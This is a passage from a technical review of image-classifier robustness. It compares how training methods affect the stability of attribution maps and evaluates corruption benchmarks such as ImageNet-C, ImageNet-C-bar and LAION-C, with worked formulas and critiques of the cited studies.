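The second derivative H″ is the activation function's curvature, or how fast its slope changes. For softplus, a smooth approximation to ReLU, the maximum curvature is β/4. With the weights (2, −1, 3), whose squared norm is 14, the attribution can change by at most 3.5 times the input change when β = 1 and at most 35 times when β = 10. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound grows without limit, which is consistent with the sudden jumps in the gradients of ReLU networks.

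For Integrated Gradients with baseline u, the corresponding bound is

( max|H′| × ‖w‖ + ½ × max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x − u‖ ) × ‖x′ − x‖

Its first term remains even when the curvature is zero. Integrated Gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by x − u, so the attribution changes with the input even in a linear model.

The one-unit network cannot produce changes in the heatmap's pattern, which are the changes that matter most to users. All its gradient attributions are multiples of w, so only their size can vary, and a heatmap scaled for display would look the same for every input. In a network with several units, the gradient is a weighted sum of the vectors wₖ, Σ aₖ · H′(wₖ·x) · wₖ. Curvature changes the relative weights in this sum, and so changes the pattern.

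### Seven networks on Imagenette

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour measure changes in the pattern only. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, they scale every attribution to length 1 and let an attack search for the input change δ that moves it furthest:

sensitivity = max over δ of ‖ φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖ − φ(x + δ)/‖φ(x + δ)‖ ‖ = 2 · sin(θ/2)

Here θ is the angle between the two attributions. The value is 0 if they point the same way, 1.41 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite. The full formula also subtracts a penalty for changing the network's output, but the penalty is only 0.001 for a change of 10 in the log-probabilities, and the predicted class doesn't have to stay the same.

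They compared seven versions of a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. To make the comparison fairer, they stopped training when the training loss reached a set threshold. These are the accuracies and the average sensitivities of the plain gradient over 500 pictures:

| Version | Accuracy | Sensitivity under attack | Sensitivity to random noise |
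|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77% | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Softplus instead of ReLU from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary training, high learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights whose close neighbours also have low loss. A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees.

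The network with a sensitivity of 0.00 has an accuracy of 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. It was trained with ReLU, which was then replaced by softplus with β = 1. For an input of 0, ReLU outputs 0 but this softplus outputs 0.69, and such differences can build up over 50 layers until the predictions are useless. This network would rank first on stability alone, so a stability score means little without the accuracy.

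The high learning rate is the most surprising entry because it needs no new loss or extra computation, whereas the gradient penalty made training about four times slower. Mehrpanah and colleagues explain its effect through the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss depends on one weight v as ½λv², where λ is the curvature. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies v by 1 − ηλ, so v shrinks towards the minimum only if λ is below 2/η. Above that threshold, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. Training can therefore settle where the curvature is below 400 at the ordinary rate of 0.005, but only where it is below 4 at the high rate of 0.5.

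This concerns curvature with respect to the weights, while attributions depend on curvature with respect to the input. An existing inequality connects the two, because a layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, so an output that responds weakly to the weights must also respond weakly to the input. The resulting proof is not conclusive, so the experiments are the main evidence. The proof compares upper bounds for a low and a high learning rate, and the network with the higher bound might still be far below it. It also assumes that the factor linking the two curvatures does not fall as the learning rate rises, which the team checked on a small MNIST network.

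They also show that a poorly tuned baseline can inflate a gain in attribution stability, just as it can for adversarial accuracy. Raising the ordinary network's learning rate increased its accuracy by six points and cut its measured sensitivity by five sixths. The other methods in the table all used a learning rate of 0.005, partly because several fail to train at higher rates, so their scores might not be their best either.

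The adversarial training in the table used a budget of 0.0001 on inputs scaled to a standard deviation of about 1, which is hundreds of times smaller than the usual ImageNet budget. The drop from 0.61 to 0.21 is interesting for such a small intervention, but it is weak evidence about adversarial training at normal strength.

The last column of the table shows that four of the seven networks are more sensitive to random noise than to the attack. The worst change within a given radius can't be smaller than a random one, so either the random changes were larger or the attack missed the worst case. The attack took ten steps of 0.01 inside a radius of 1, so if each step had a length of 0.01, it covered at most a tenth of the allowed distance. It also follows second derivatives, which don't capture the jumps between a ReLU network's linear pieces. The sensitivities under attack are therefore best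 read as lower bounds. Under random noise, the high learning rate still reduces sensitivity, but only by about a third.

The ranking changes with the dataset and the attribution method. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty raised sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.57, while adversarial training lowered it to 0.18 and the high learning rate lowered it to 0.24. On Imagenette, sharpness-aware minimisation halved the sensitivity of the plain gradient but raised that of Integrated Gradients from 0.10 to 0.16.

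### Why the gains often fail to reach attention maps

In a vision transformer's attention layers, each patch of the picture draws information from the others. Attention weights measure how much each patch contributes, and people often display them as an explanation. In most transformers a softmax function produces these weights, so they are positive and sum to 1.

How far such a map can move depends on how concentrated it can become, which Mehrpanah and colleagues measure by its entropy:

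entropy = −Σ Aᵢ · log Aᵢ

If a layer with four patches must always weight them equally, at 0.25 each, its entropy is 1.39, the maximum, and no attack can change the map. If the layer can also produce weights of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), with an entropy of 0.17, an attack might move the peak to a different patch, and the distance between the two maps would be 1.36. The lower the minimum entropy, the more an attack can change the map.

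A high learning rate lowers this minimum because it leads to larger weights in the part of the network that computes attention. It therefore reduces curvature but also allows sharper attention maps, which can change more. On Imagenette, a high learning rate lowered the sensitivity of the plain gradient in a vision transformer from 0.11 to 0.07, but raised the sensitivity of attention rollout, which combines the attention maps of all layers, from 0.12 to 0.35. The gradient penalty raised rollout's sensitivity to 0.30, while the weak adversarial training lowered it slightly, to 0.10.

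To test this explanation, the team replaced softmax with attention weights that don't have to sum to 1. A high learning rate then lowered the sensitivity of attention rollout from 0.29 to 0.17. This supports the idea that normalisation causes the problem, but the replacement is a weak remedy. A sensitivity of 0.17 is still worse than the 0.12 of an ordinary softmax transformer, and a method that combines attention with gradients became less stable, with its sensitivity rising from 0.73 to 1.01. The benefit appeared with only one of the activation functions the team tried.

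### Adversarial training with and without smoothing

Bhusal and colleagues trained three networks on each of three datasets: one with ordinary training, one with PGD adversarial training, and one with adversarial training and an added smoothing block. The block is near the start of the network. It blurs the internal features with a 3 × 3 Gaussian filter, recombines the blurred features using learned weights, and adds the result to the original features. This is meant to dampen fine-grained fluctuations that could make the gradient change quickly.

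The training settings were otherwise identical, so any difference between the two adversarially trained networks should come from the block or from chance. The blurring might not be the cause, because the block also adds learned weights. Testing a block with those weights but no blur would have separated the two effects.

Each attribution score is an average over 1,000 test pictures that all three networks classify correctly. This makes the comparison fairer but restricts the results to relatively easy pictures. This requirement excludes at least 19% of the test set on CIFAR-10 and at least a third on Imagenette, because the least accurate network misclassifies that many.

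The first stability measure adds Gaussian noise to a picture, keeps the noisy copy if the predicted class stays the same, and compares the two attribution maps by their structural similarity (SSIM). Within a small window, the similarity of maps a and b is

SSIM = (2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂) / ( (μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂) )

where μ is the average score in each map, σ² the variance and σₐ_b the covariance between the maps. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Averaging over all windows gives the final score, which is 1 for identical maps.

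Relative Output Stability (ROS) instead compares the change in the attribution with the change in the network's class scores z:

ROS = max over x′ of ‖ (φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x) ‖ / max( ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖, c )

The division by φ(x) is feature by feature, x′ is a nearby input with the same predicted class, and c is a small constant. Lower values are better.

The Gini index measures sparsity, or how far an attribution concentrates on a few features. It sorts the n absolute scores from smallest to largest and computes

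Gini = 1 − 2 × Σₖ ( φ₍ₖ₎ / ‖φ‖₁ ) × (n − k + 0.5)/n

The Gini index is 0 if all scores are equal and close to 1 if one feature out of many has all the attribution. For the six scores (0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04), it is 0.40. Swapping neighbouring scores changes the explanation but not the Gini index, so sparsity does not measure stability.

ROAD, finally, is a test of faithfulness. It removes the highest-scoring pixels step by step and fills the gaps with a noisy estimate based on neighbouring pixels, so that the picture looks less artificial than it would with black holes. The score is the average drop in the network's output over L steps:

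ROAD score = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ ( f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) )

A larger drop suggests that the attribution found pixels the network relies on. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with plain gradients as the attributions:

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 4.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
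| ROS (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ROAD (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Adversarial training made the attribution maps sparser and, as measured by SSIM, more stable under noise. Smoothing raised SSIM further, most clearly on Imagenette. But adversarial training worsened ROS on all three datasets.

The 54.3% accuracy calls for some caution because the training budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. Rice and colleagues trained a similar network that reached at most 56.8% under PGD at 8/255, so 54.3% at three times that budget would be very surprising. The test probably used a smaller budget or a different pixel scale.

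Smoothing's effect on ROS was mixed. On CIFAR-10, it improved the score for plain gradients by only 0.01. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training worsened the score from 11.03 to 13.12, and smoothing lowered it to 11.77, undoing about two thirds of the increase. For Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, the smoothed network scores 4.36 in the main results but 4.16 in a later comparison of filters. The ordinary network scores 4.25, so it's unclear whether smoothing left the attributions more or less stable than ordinary training did.

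On Fashion-MNIST, replacing the Gaussian filter with a median filter produced the best ROS of any network for plain gradients (10.01) and the worst for Integrated Gradients (11.94). The general claim that smoothing restores output-side stability seems too strong, because results differ this much between attribution methods and there are no figures for the spread between training runs.

The ROAD scores are a little more reassuring, since they suggest that the sparser maps did not become less faithful on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, however, smoothing lowered the score for Integrated Gradients from 0.31 to 0.28. ROAD scores are also hard to compare between networks, because one network's output may drop more than another's regardless of which pixels are removed. Removing randomly chosen pixels from both networks' inputs would provide a reference.

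### What 65 people thought of the maps

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student rated maps from all three networks for 20 pictures, in random order and without knowing which network had produced them. The scale ran from 1 to 5:

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
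| The map gives enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| The map makes me trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the improvement in the ratings. Smoothing added 0.34 points for information and only 0.06 for trust, although a clear majority preferred the smoothed maps when shown all three side by side. Students described the ordinary maps as noisy and those from adversarial training as sharp but incomplete.

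These ratings measure how convincing the maps look. The students didn't have to predict what a network would do or identify its mistakes, so the study can't show that the smoothed maps helped them understand the networks better. A convincing map could even do harm by increasing trust in wrong predictions.

### How a steadier map can have a worse score

SSIM and ROS may disagree about adversarial training because ROS divides the change in the attribution by the change in the class scores. Adversarial training teaches a network to keep those scores steady, so it can shrink the denominator. Suppose a small input change alters an ordinary network's attribution by 0.40, in relative terms, and its class scores by 0.20, which gives a ratio of 2.0. If adversarial training lowers these changes to 0.22 and 0.10, the ratio rises to 2.2. ROS is then worse, even though the attribution is almost twice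 as stable for the same input change.

The numerator can also penalise sparse maps. ROS divides each feature's change by the feature's original score, so a rise from 0.001 to 0.003 contributes a relative change of 2, while a fall from 0.40 to 0.30 contributes only 0.25. A sparser map has more features with scores near zero, and changes in those scores that are too small for a user to notice can dominate the result. Adversarial training raised the Gini index on CIFAR-10 from 0.49 to 0.68, so this effect may be considerable.

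Bhusal and colleagues interpret the higher ROS as a real weakness, in which explanations fluctuate although the output hardly changes. They may be right, but the ratio alone can't establish this. Reporting the changes in attribution and class scores separately, for the same perturbed images, would show which caused the increase.

The two 2026 studies therefore don't contradict each other about adversarial training. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured how much the attribution changes for a limited change in the input and found an improvement, which SSIM also showed. ROS measures how much the attribution changes relative to the output. The input-based measures are more relevant for someone who wants similar pictures to get similar heatmaps.

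### How adversarial accuracy relates to attribution stability

Researchers noticed early on that adversarially trained networks have clearer gradient maps. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, tried to explain this through alignment, which measures how closely the gradient resembles the picture:

alignment(x) = |x·∇f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

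For a linear classifier with no offset, alignment equals the ℓ2 distance from x to the decision boundary, so a more robust classifier must have a better-aligned gradient. An offset breaks this equality. For example, if the three-input classifier has weights (2, −1, 3) and an offset of −1.05, its alignment at the input (0.50, 0.40, 0.20) is 1.2/3.74 = 0.32, but the distance to the boundary is only 0.15/3.74 = 0.04.

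Etmann and colleagues then trained networks with different penalties on the size of the loss gradient, which made them robust to different degrees. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both ImageNet and MNIST, but on MNIST it levelled off among the most robust networks. Within a single network, alignment and robustness were closely correlated across MNIST pictures but showed no visible correlation across ImageNet pictures. A clear heatmap for a photograph therefore doesn't show that the network's prediction for it is hard to attack. A whole network can also have readable gradients without being robust, as the ensemble defence did with 11% adversarial accuracy.

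Alignment is also a different property from stability. Adversarial accuracy depends on how far the class scores can move, and gradient attributions on how quickly the slope changes, and either can be good while the other is bad. The three-input classifier has perfectly stable attributions but is easy to attack. For the opposite case, take a classifier that predicts "positive" when

f(x) = 1 + 0.001 · sin(1000x)

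is above zero. The score always stays between 0.999 and 1.001, so no attack can change the prediction. Its gradient is cos(1000x), which can swing from 1 to −1 when x moves by about 0.003. The predictions are perfectly robust and the attributions are extremely unstable.

Real networks are less extreme, and adversarial training often improves both adversarial accuracy and attribution stability because it discourages large gradients around the training images. But the size of one gain doesn't reliably predict the size of the other, so each has to be measured separately. On Imagenette, adversarial training with smoothing made attribution maps much steadier under noise, but accuracy under PGD rose only from 1.6% to 13.5%.

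### Separating the explainer from the network

As Ghorbani and colleagues noted, an unstable attribution may accurately describe an unstable network. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) want a test that detects only the attribution method's faults. They object that a network can respond very differently to two pictures that look alike to a person. In one of their tests, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted class about half the time.

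They therefore count x̃ as similar to x only if the predicted class's score also stays close:

|z_y(x) − z_y(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x̃ − x‖₂ ≤ ρ

Their measure, output-similarity robustness (OSR), is the average distance ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖₂ over such inputs. They find these inputs by training a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes pictures while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. Each test picture needs its own generator, with about 1,500 copies of that picture as the real examples. Training takes about 46 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture, or nearly 13 hours for a thousand.

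Kiourti and colleagues compared eight attribution methods on well-trained and badly trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the well-trained network had an accuracy of 83.9% and the badly trained one 56.9%. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both kinds of network. The ranking did change under an older measure of sensitivity, which compares an image with nearby training images. By that measure, Integrated Gradients was the least stable method on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network and the fourth most stable on the badly trained one.

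A consistent ranking may still be wrong, though. OSR uses absolute distances, so a method that produces larger attribution scores will tend to look less stable on every network. The condition on the output is also loose. The experiments used δ = 5, and a drop of 5 in one class's score can lower the network's confidence from 99% to 40% if the other scores stay the same. As printed, the generator's loss rewards lowering the score until the drop reaches δ. The tests covered only MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, and none of the networks had adversarial training.

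A more basic problem with using OSR to measure refinement is that it is meant to rate an attribution method the same regardless of the network's quality. The better it does this, the less it can show about a change to the network. It is better suited to choosing an attribution method than to deciding whether training helped.

The choice of method can have a huge effect by itself, as Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, show. Their method, ERIG, leaves the network unchanged. Like Integrated Gradients, it follows a path from a baseline to the picture, but at each step it divides the change in output among the features with the weights

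wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where g is the gradient and τ is a temperature that controls how evenly the weights are spread. For the gradient (2, −1, 3), the weights are 0.15, 0.06 and 0.79 at τ = 3. At τ = 30 they are 0.32, 0.29 and 0.38. A small change in the gradient has less effect when τ is high, because the weights hardly depend on the gradient at all.

With τ = 3, on a 101-layer ResNet and ImageNet pictures, the largest change in the attribution among 50 random perturbations was 0.69 for Integrated Gradients and 0.000086 for ERIG. Most of this difference, a factor of about 8,000, comes from the size of the scores. Spreading a total of 1 evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture gives an attribution with a norm of 0.0026, while giving it all to one value gives a norm of 1. A measure that divides by the size of the attribution and of the picture fell by a smaller but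 still large factor of 28, from 30.3 to 1.07.

The improvement didn't make the attributions less faithful by the usual tests. When Myana and colleagues revealed pixels in order of attribution and recorded the network's confidence, ERIG scored 0.489, Integrated Gradients 0.395 and the best rival 0.492. But these tests depend only on the order of the pixels, so they can miss much of the flattening. At very high temperatures the map becomes nearly uniform, which makes it stable but uninformative. In the experiments, stability levelled off at high temperatures while faithfulness and the ability to locate objects declined.

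A before-and-after comparison therefore has to use the same attribution method, with the same settings, on both networks. If the refinement includes a new attribution method as well as new training, the evaluator can measure all four combinations. Suppose the relative changes in the attribution are:

| | Old attribution method | New attribution method |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.40 | 0.10 |
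| Refined network | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The change is 78% smaller for the refined network under the new method than for the original network under the old one. Under either method, the new training alone reduces the change by 10%.

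## Corrupted-image tests: CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are the standard tests of how well a network classifies images damaged by things like fog, camera shake and heavy compression. Such damage changes an image far more than an adversarial attack, which makes whatever small change does the most harm, but it isn't designed to fool a particular network. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced both tests in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They used programs that imitate the damage to alter the CIFAR-10 test images and the ImageNet validation images, respectively.

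### Corruption types and scores

The tests have 15 corruption types in four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic transformation (stretching small regions), pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 types comes in five severities, which makes 75 altered copies of every picture. The tests are meant to show how well a network handles damage it has not seen before, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these 15 types and ask anyone who does to say so clearly. Researchers may train on other distortions. They can use four extra types to choose settings: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

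Let E(s, c) be a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s. Its corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

AlexNet is an early image network that serves as a yardstick, because some corruptions are much harder than others. It misclassifies 92.3% of pictures with impulse noise but only 56.5% of those with altered brightness. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE over the 15 types, and lower is better. A relative version measures how much the error rises above the network's own clean error:

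relative CE(c) = Σₛ ( E(s, c) − E_clean ) / Σₛ ( E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean )

The two can rank networks in opposite orders. Here are approximate figures for elastic transformations, reconstructed from the published scores:

| | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 43.5% | 30.2% | 23.9% |
| Average error over five severities | 64.6% | 58.1% | 54.9% |
| Corruption error | 100% | 90% | 85% |
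| Rise above clean error (points) | 21.1 | 27.9 | 31.0 |
| Relative corruption error | 100% | 132% | 147% |

ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than ResNet-18 on the corrupted images, but it loses more accuracy relative to its performance on clean ones. Over all 15 corruption types, its mCE is better (76.7% against 84.7%) and its relative mCE is slightly worse (105.0% against 103.9%).

### What an average hides

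A refinement can improve plain average accuracy while worsening the mCE. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 81.0%, but it worsened the mCE from 100% to 108%, with the ordinary network as the baseline.

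This happens because the corruption error divides a network's error by the ordinary network's error, which was only 5.1% on pictures with altered brightness and 10.0% on foggy ones. Adversarial training raised these errors to 13.0% and 27.4%, giving corruption errors of 255% and 273%. Over the other 13 types of corruption, the mCE is about 84%, a clear improvement.

The relative version would be misleading here for a different reason, since it treats lower accuracy on clean pictures as an improvement. A network that misclassified everything would have a perfect relative mCE of zero. The ordinary network's accuracy falls by 19.0 points between clean and corrupted pictures, and the adversarially trained network's falls by only 6.3, but 9.0 points of that 12.7-point difference come from the adversarially trained network's lower accuracy on clean pictures.

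Averaging over severities can also hide a change in which model does better. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) tested Fast PAT, a form of adversarial training that limits changes to an image by how different they make it look. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the Fast PAT network averaged 45.2% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 47.5% for an ordinary network. It was nine percentage points behind at the mildest severity but led by 29.1% to 25.4% at the harshest. The Fast PAT network was larger, so the training method may not explain the whole difference.

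### Adversarial training helps with noise and hurts with fog

Adversarial training can improve accuracy on corrupted images when the training attacks are small. Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with different ℓ∞ budgets and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy was 74.5% with ordinary training, 73.8% with adversarial training at the usual budget of 8/255, and 82.7% at 1/255. Many earlier papers had concluded that adversarial training doesn't help with corruptions, but they had usually tested public networks trained to resist large attacks. Choosing the network with the highest adversarial accuracy at 8/255 would also have missed the gain.

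They also broke down the results for ℓ2 training by corruption type. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 83.4% | 83.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 77.2% | 81.5% |
| Defocus blur | 83.8% | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 90.2% | 86.7% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 77.5% | 61.5% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 63.5% | 50.5% |
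| Average of all 15 | 74.6% | 83.4% | 79.4% |

At the best budget, accuracy rises by 8.8 points on average but falls by 11 points on fog and 13 on contrast. It falls on both even at 0.01, the smallest budget tested. The ordinary network is probably the better choice for a camera used on foggy roads, despite its lower average accuracy.

The gain was also much smaller on larger images. On the 100-class ImageNet subset, the best ℓ2 budget raised accuracy on corrupted images by only 0.9 points, from 47.5% to 48.4%.

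### The explanation by spatial frequency

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes from one part of a picture to the next. Consider a row of four pixels. Adding (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) is a low-frequency change, and adding (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) is a high-frequency one, although both have an ℓ2 size of 0.2. The Fourier transform splits any change to a picture into waves of different frequencies. For a corruption C, the high-frequency share is

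‖H( C(x) − x )‖² / ‖C(x) − x‖²

where H is a filter that keeps only the highest frequencies. Noise has a large share, while fog and contrast changes consist mostly of low frequencies. Blur mainly alters fine detail, so it also counts as a high-frequency corruption.

They hypothesize that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns, which fog and low contrast disturb. To test this, they first added waves of a fixed size to 1,000 test pictures, one frequency at a time, and recorded the error for each frequency. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the error at higher frequencies but raised it at the lowest ones.

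They also trained a network without adversarial examples, behind a filter that removes high frequencies. Its accuracy rose from 56.8% to 87.7% on glass blur and from 67.7% to 74.5% on shot noise, but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, because the filter forced the network to rely on low frequencies and produced the same trade-off.

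However, frequency doesn't explain everything. When Yin's team trained a network on noise with the same frequencies as fog, accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3% instead of rising. They suggest that a network can do without high frequencies but not low ones, which carry most of the content of natural pictures.

Training on a wider mix of image transformations reduced the trade-off. AutoAugment, which uses a learned mix, raised average accuracy to 86% and lowered the mCE to 64%, even after the team removed its brightness and contrast changes. It improved accuracy on every corruption type except pixelation.

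### Training that comes too close to the test

Removing the exact test corruptions from training may not make the test fair, because training on one type of noise can also raise accuracy on others. When Kireev and colleagues added Gaussian noise to half the training images, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 91.2% on shot noise and from 51.4% to 87.3% on impulse noise. Leaving Gaussian noise out of the final average would not remove these gains.

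Training augmentations can also overlap with test corruptions in less obvious ways. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained networks on images made by overlaying shifted or otherwise moved copies of a picture. The networks became much better at handling motion blur, even though no blur filter was used in training, because overlaid, shifted copies look blurred.

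To measure such similarity, they describe a transformation t by its average effect on h, the last hidden layer of a network with ordinary training:

f(t) = average over pictures x of [ h(t(x)) − h(x) ]

The distance from a training scheme to a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average effect to the nearest of many sampled training transformations:

minimal sample distance = min over a of ‖ f(a) − average over c of f(c) ‖

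Suppose h has only two numbers, the corruption lies at (3, 0), and the sampled training transformations lie at (0, 4), (2, 0) and (−5, 1). The minimal distance is 1, although the average transformation is more than 4 away. The minimum is the better measure because a network can learn from rare examples. When the team mixed impulse noise with motion blur in training, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

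They then trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so training on transformations more similar to a corruption generally went with lower error on it. The distance measure worked poorly for brightness.

The next step was a test with less overlap. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and chose the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, adjusting the severities so that a network with ordinary training found the two tests about equally hard. They fixed the selection method before looking at how the training schemes scored. The result is ImageNet-C̄, pronounced "C-bar". These are error rates for a ResNet-50, with the gain over ordinary training in brackets:

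| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% (3.1) | 55.7% (2.0) |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% (8.8) | 56.6% (1.1) |
| AugMix | 49.2% (8.9) | 52.4% (5.3) |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% (17.1) | 48.3% (9.4) |

Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of a picture, and AugMix overlays several altered copies of the picture. The two methods perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian loses seven eighths of its gain and AugMix loses about two fifths. Five networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline, so the new test isn't simply harder.

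Even the smaller gains depend on which corruptions the test includes. Without two of the ten corruptions (a checkerboard pattern and a kind of noise), Patch Gaussian's error is 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training.

Mintun and colleagues conclude that corruption types need their own validation and test split, and that the four extra types are too similar to the main 15 to be used for validation. Kireev and colleagues chose their budgets using the test corruptions, then chose again using the extra four. The best budget changed in only one of six cases, and test accuracy was unaffected. This is reassuring for a method with one setting to tune, but a researcher choosing among dozens of augmentations has far more opportunity to overfit to the test corruptions.

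### LAION-C and training data from the web

A network trained on a huge set of web images has probably seen fog, blur and compression. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that images like those in ImageNet-C are easy to find in LAION-400M, a public web dataset. A high score on ImageNet-C could therefore reflect familiarity with these corruptions rather than an ability to handle new ones.

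They designed six distortions that are very unlikely to appear on the web:

- a mosaic of other pictures with matching colours
- digital glitches that shift strips and colour channels
- a redrawing of the picture in short vertical lines
- overlapping geometric shapes
- small patches of other pictures, called stickers
- a checkerboard of lighter and darker squares

Each distortion in LAION-C has five levels, and the test uses 273 pictures from each of 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat". On a standard measure of the distance between sets of pictures, LAION-C is about 70 from the web data and ImageNet-C is about 40.

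Nineteen students also took the test in a darkened laboratory, seeing each picture for 2.5 seconds. Their average accuracy was 47.0%, and the best human scores on the six distortions averaged 55.2%. The best network, a large transformer called EVA-G, scored 67.5%, while a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. People still outscored the networks on mosaics, with a top score of 58.0% against 53.6% for the best network.

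Networks that outscore people may still recognize objects differently. At the highest level, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some networks use what remains of the background. Networks with similar overall scores can also differ widely on each type of image. Two transformers scored 47.7% and 47.1% overall, but the first scored 11.8% on geometric shapes and 43.8% on stickers, while the second scored 42.4% on shapes and 17.6% on stickers.

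Like scores on its predecessors, LAION-C scores can be inflated by training on the test distortions. Fine-tuning one network on other pictures with the same six distortions raised its average accuracy from about 57% to 88%. The experiment was meant to check that the pictures still contained enough information to classify them, but it also shows how much a refinement could gain by including the test distortions. Because the distortions are so artificial, even a real improvement on them may be weak evidence of robustness to fog or a dirty lens.

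### Newer tests

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) extended corruption testing to models that answer questions about pictures, using 49 types of change in 133 settings. Severity was a poor guide to difficulty. On one set of questions, mild glass blur lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points, while a strong reduction in brightness lowered them by only 1.6.

They also report the largest drop and the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy, because averages can hide such failures. Qwen3-VL-30B lost less than two points on average but 29.4 points in its worst setting. They measured accuracy without any picture too, because a model may guess some answers from the question alone. A small drop under corruption may therefore mean only that the model hardly used the picture.

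Recent papers on image classifiers often combine several tests. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses ImageNet-C, ImageNet-C̄ and ImageNet-3DCC only for testing. ImageNet-3DCC adds 12 corruptions based on three-dimensional scenes. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) tests on both the C and C̄ sets, and its comparison includes a noise-based method from which it excludes the test sets' noise types. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) criticises the usual grouping of corruptions by benchmark design and favours grouping them by how they arise when a picture is made. This could make it easier to choose corruptions that match a particular use.

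### Setting up a before-and-after test

An evaluator who wants to know whether a refinement improved resistance to corruption can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the corruption types, severities and software before starting the refinement. Reserve some dissimilar types for the final test and use others to choose settings.
2. List every augmentation used in training, including any in the original network's training, and measure its distance to each test corruption. If the gains occur only where the distance is small, the refinement has probably taught the network about those corruptions and little else.
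3. Test both networks on the same altered files. The public ImageNet-C pictures have been through light JPEG compression, so results can differ from those on corruptions applied in memory, especially for fine-grained noise.
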